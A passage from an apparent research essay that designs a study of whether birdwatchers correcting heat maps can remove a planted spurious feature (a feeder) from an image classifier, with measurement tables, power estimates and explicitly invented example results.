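The decoy's rarity raises another problem, which earlier studies mostly avoided by choosing examples that contained the bug. If the word appears in 3.3% of reviews, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen reviews has about a 49% chance of seeing it and a 14% chance of seeing it at least twice, which is probably the minimum for noticing a pattern. An excellent explanation method could still fail because nobody looked at the right example, so the test has to include the procedure that chooses the examples. Idahl and colleagues did not test their decoys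 on participants, so we don't yet know how many people would find "movie" suspicious even if they saw it highlighted.

### Measuring the whole chain

A study linking people's corrections to changes in the model could use bird photographs, because birdwatchers are easier to recruit than radiologists. The researchers would plant a natural decoy, for example by deleting training photographs until only one species appears at a garden feeder. They would train one network on the altered photographs and another on photographs without the decoy. To confirm that the first network relies on the feeder and the second doesn't, they could edit feeders into or out of test photographs and see which predictions change. Several experts would mark the valid evidence in each photograph before seeing any heat map.

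Three groups of birdwatchers would each work for 30 minutes. The first would see heat maps and correct them. The second would mark irrelevant regions without seeing heat maps, to test whether the explanations help. The third would label photographs. The software should choose photographs as it would in practice, shuffle them for each person, and include both sound and faulty explanations. Nobody should be told about the feeder in advance.

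The six premises about conveying knowledge suggest what to record for the group that sees heat maps:

| Link in the chain | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Whether editing the highlighted feature changes the prediction |
| The person reads it as intended | Answers to questions about the heat map, including some it can't answer |
| The person notices a bad reason | Sensitivity (d′) and criterion |
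| The person knows a better one | Whether their spoken or written reason matches the experts' |
| The interface lets them express it | How far the region they marked matches the reason they gave |
| The update does what they intended | Accuracy without the decoy, and remaining reliance on it |

The researchers would then train a separate network on each person's answers, because pooling everyone's corrections would hide the differences between good and bad correctors. They could pool the corrections afterwards to see whether a majority vote helps. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80% power, they would need about 64 people per group, or 192 for three groups. They would also train the network several times on each person's answers and average the results, to reduce the effect of chance.

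The remaining controls don't need any participants. With invented numbers, the results on photographs where the feeder no longer predicts the species might be:

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More training without feedback | 60% |
| Random corrections | 62% |
| 30 minutes of labels | 67% |
| 30 minutes of people's corrections | 74% |
| The experts' corrections for the same photographs | 86% |

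Here people's corrections gained 14 points over no feedback, but random masks would have gained two of them. The content of the corrections therefore added 12 points, half of the 24 that the experts' corrections added. In 30 minutes, correcting heat maps gained seven points more than labelling did, or 0.23 more per minute.

The researchers could use the same data to simulate fixing the mistakes people actually made, one kind at a time, and see which kind did the most damage. They could take each person's corrections, undo only the changes to sound explanations, and retrain the network. In a separate run, they could keep the person's corrections as they were and add the ones the person had missed. If, for example, the first repair raised accuracy from 74% to 83% and the second raised it only to 76%, developers would gain more by preventing people from changing sound explanations than by helping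 them find more faults.

Other researchers could reuse the recorded answers to test simulated users. They could have a language model correct the same heat maps, then train a network on its corrections. If the language model missed the same faults and rejected the same good reasons as the birdwatchers, and its corrections changed the network about as much as theirs did, it might reasonably replace them in further experiments on that task. It would not be a suitable replacement if it found the feeder every time and most birdwatchers didn't.
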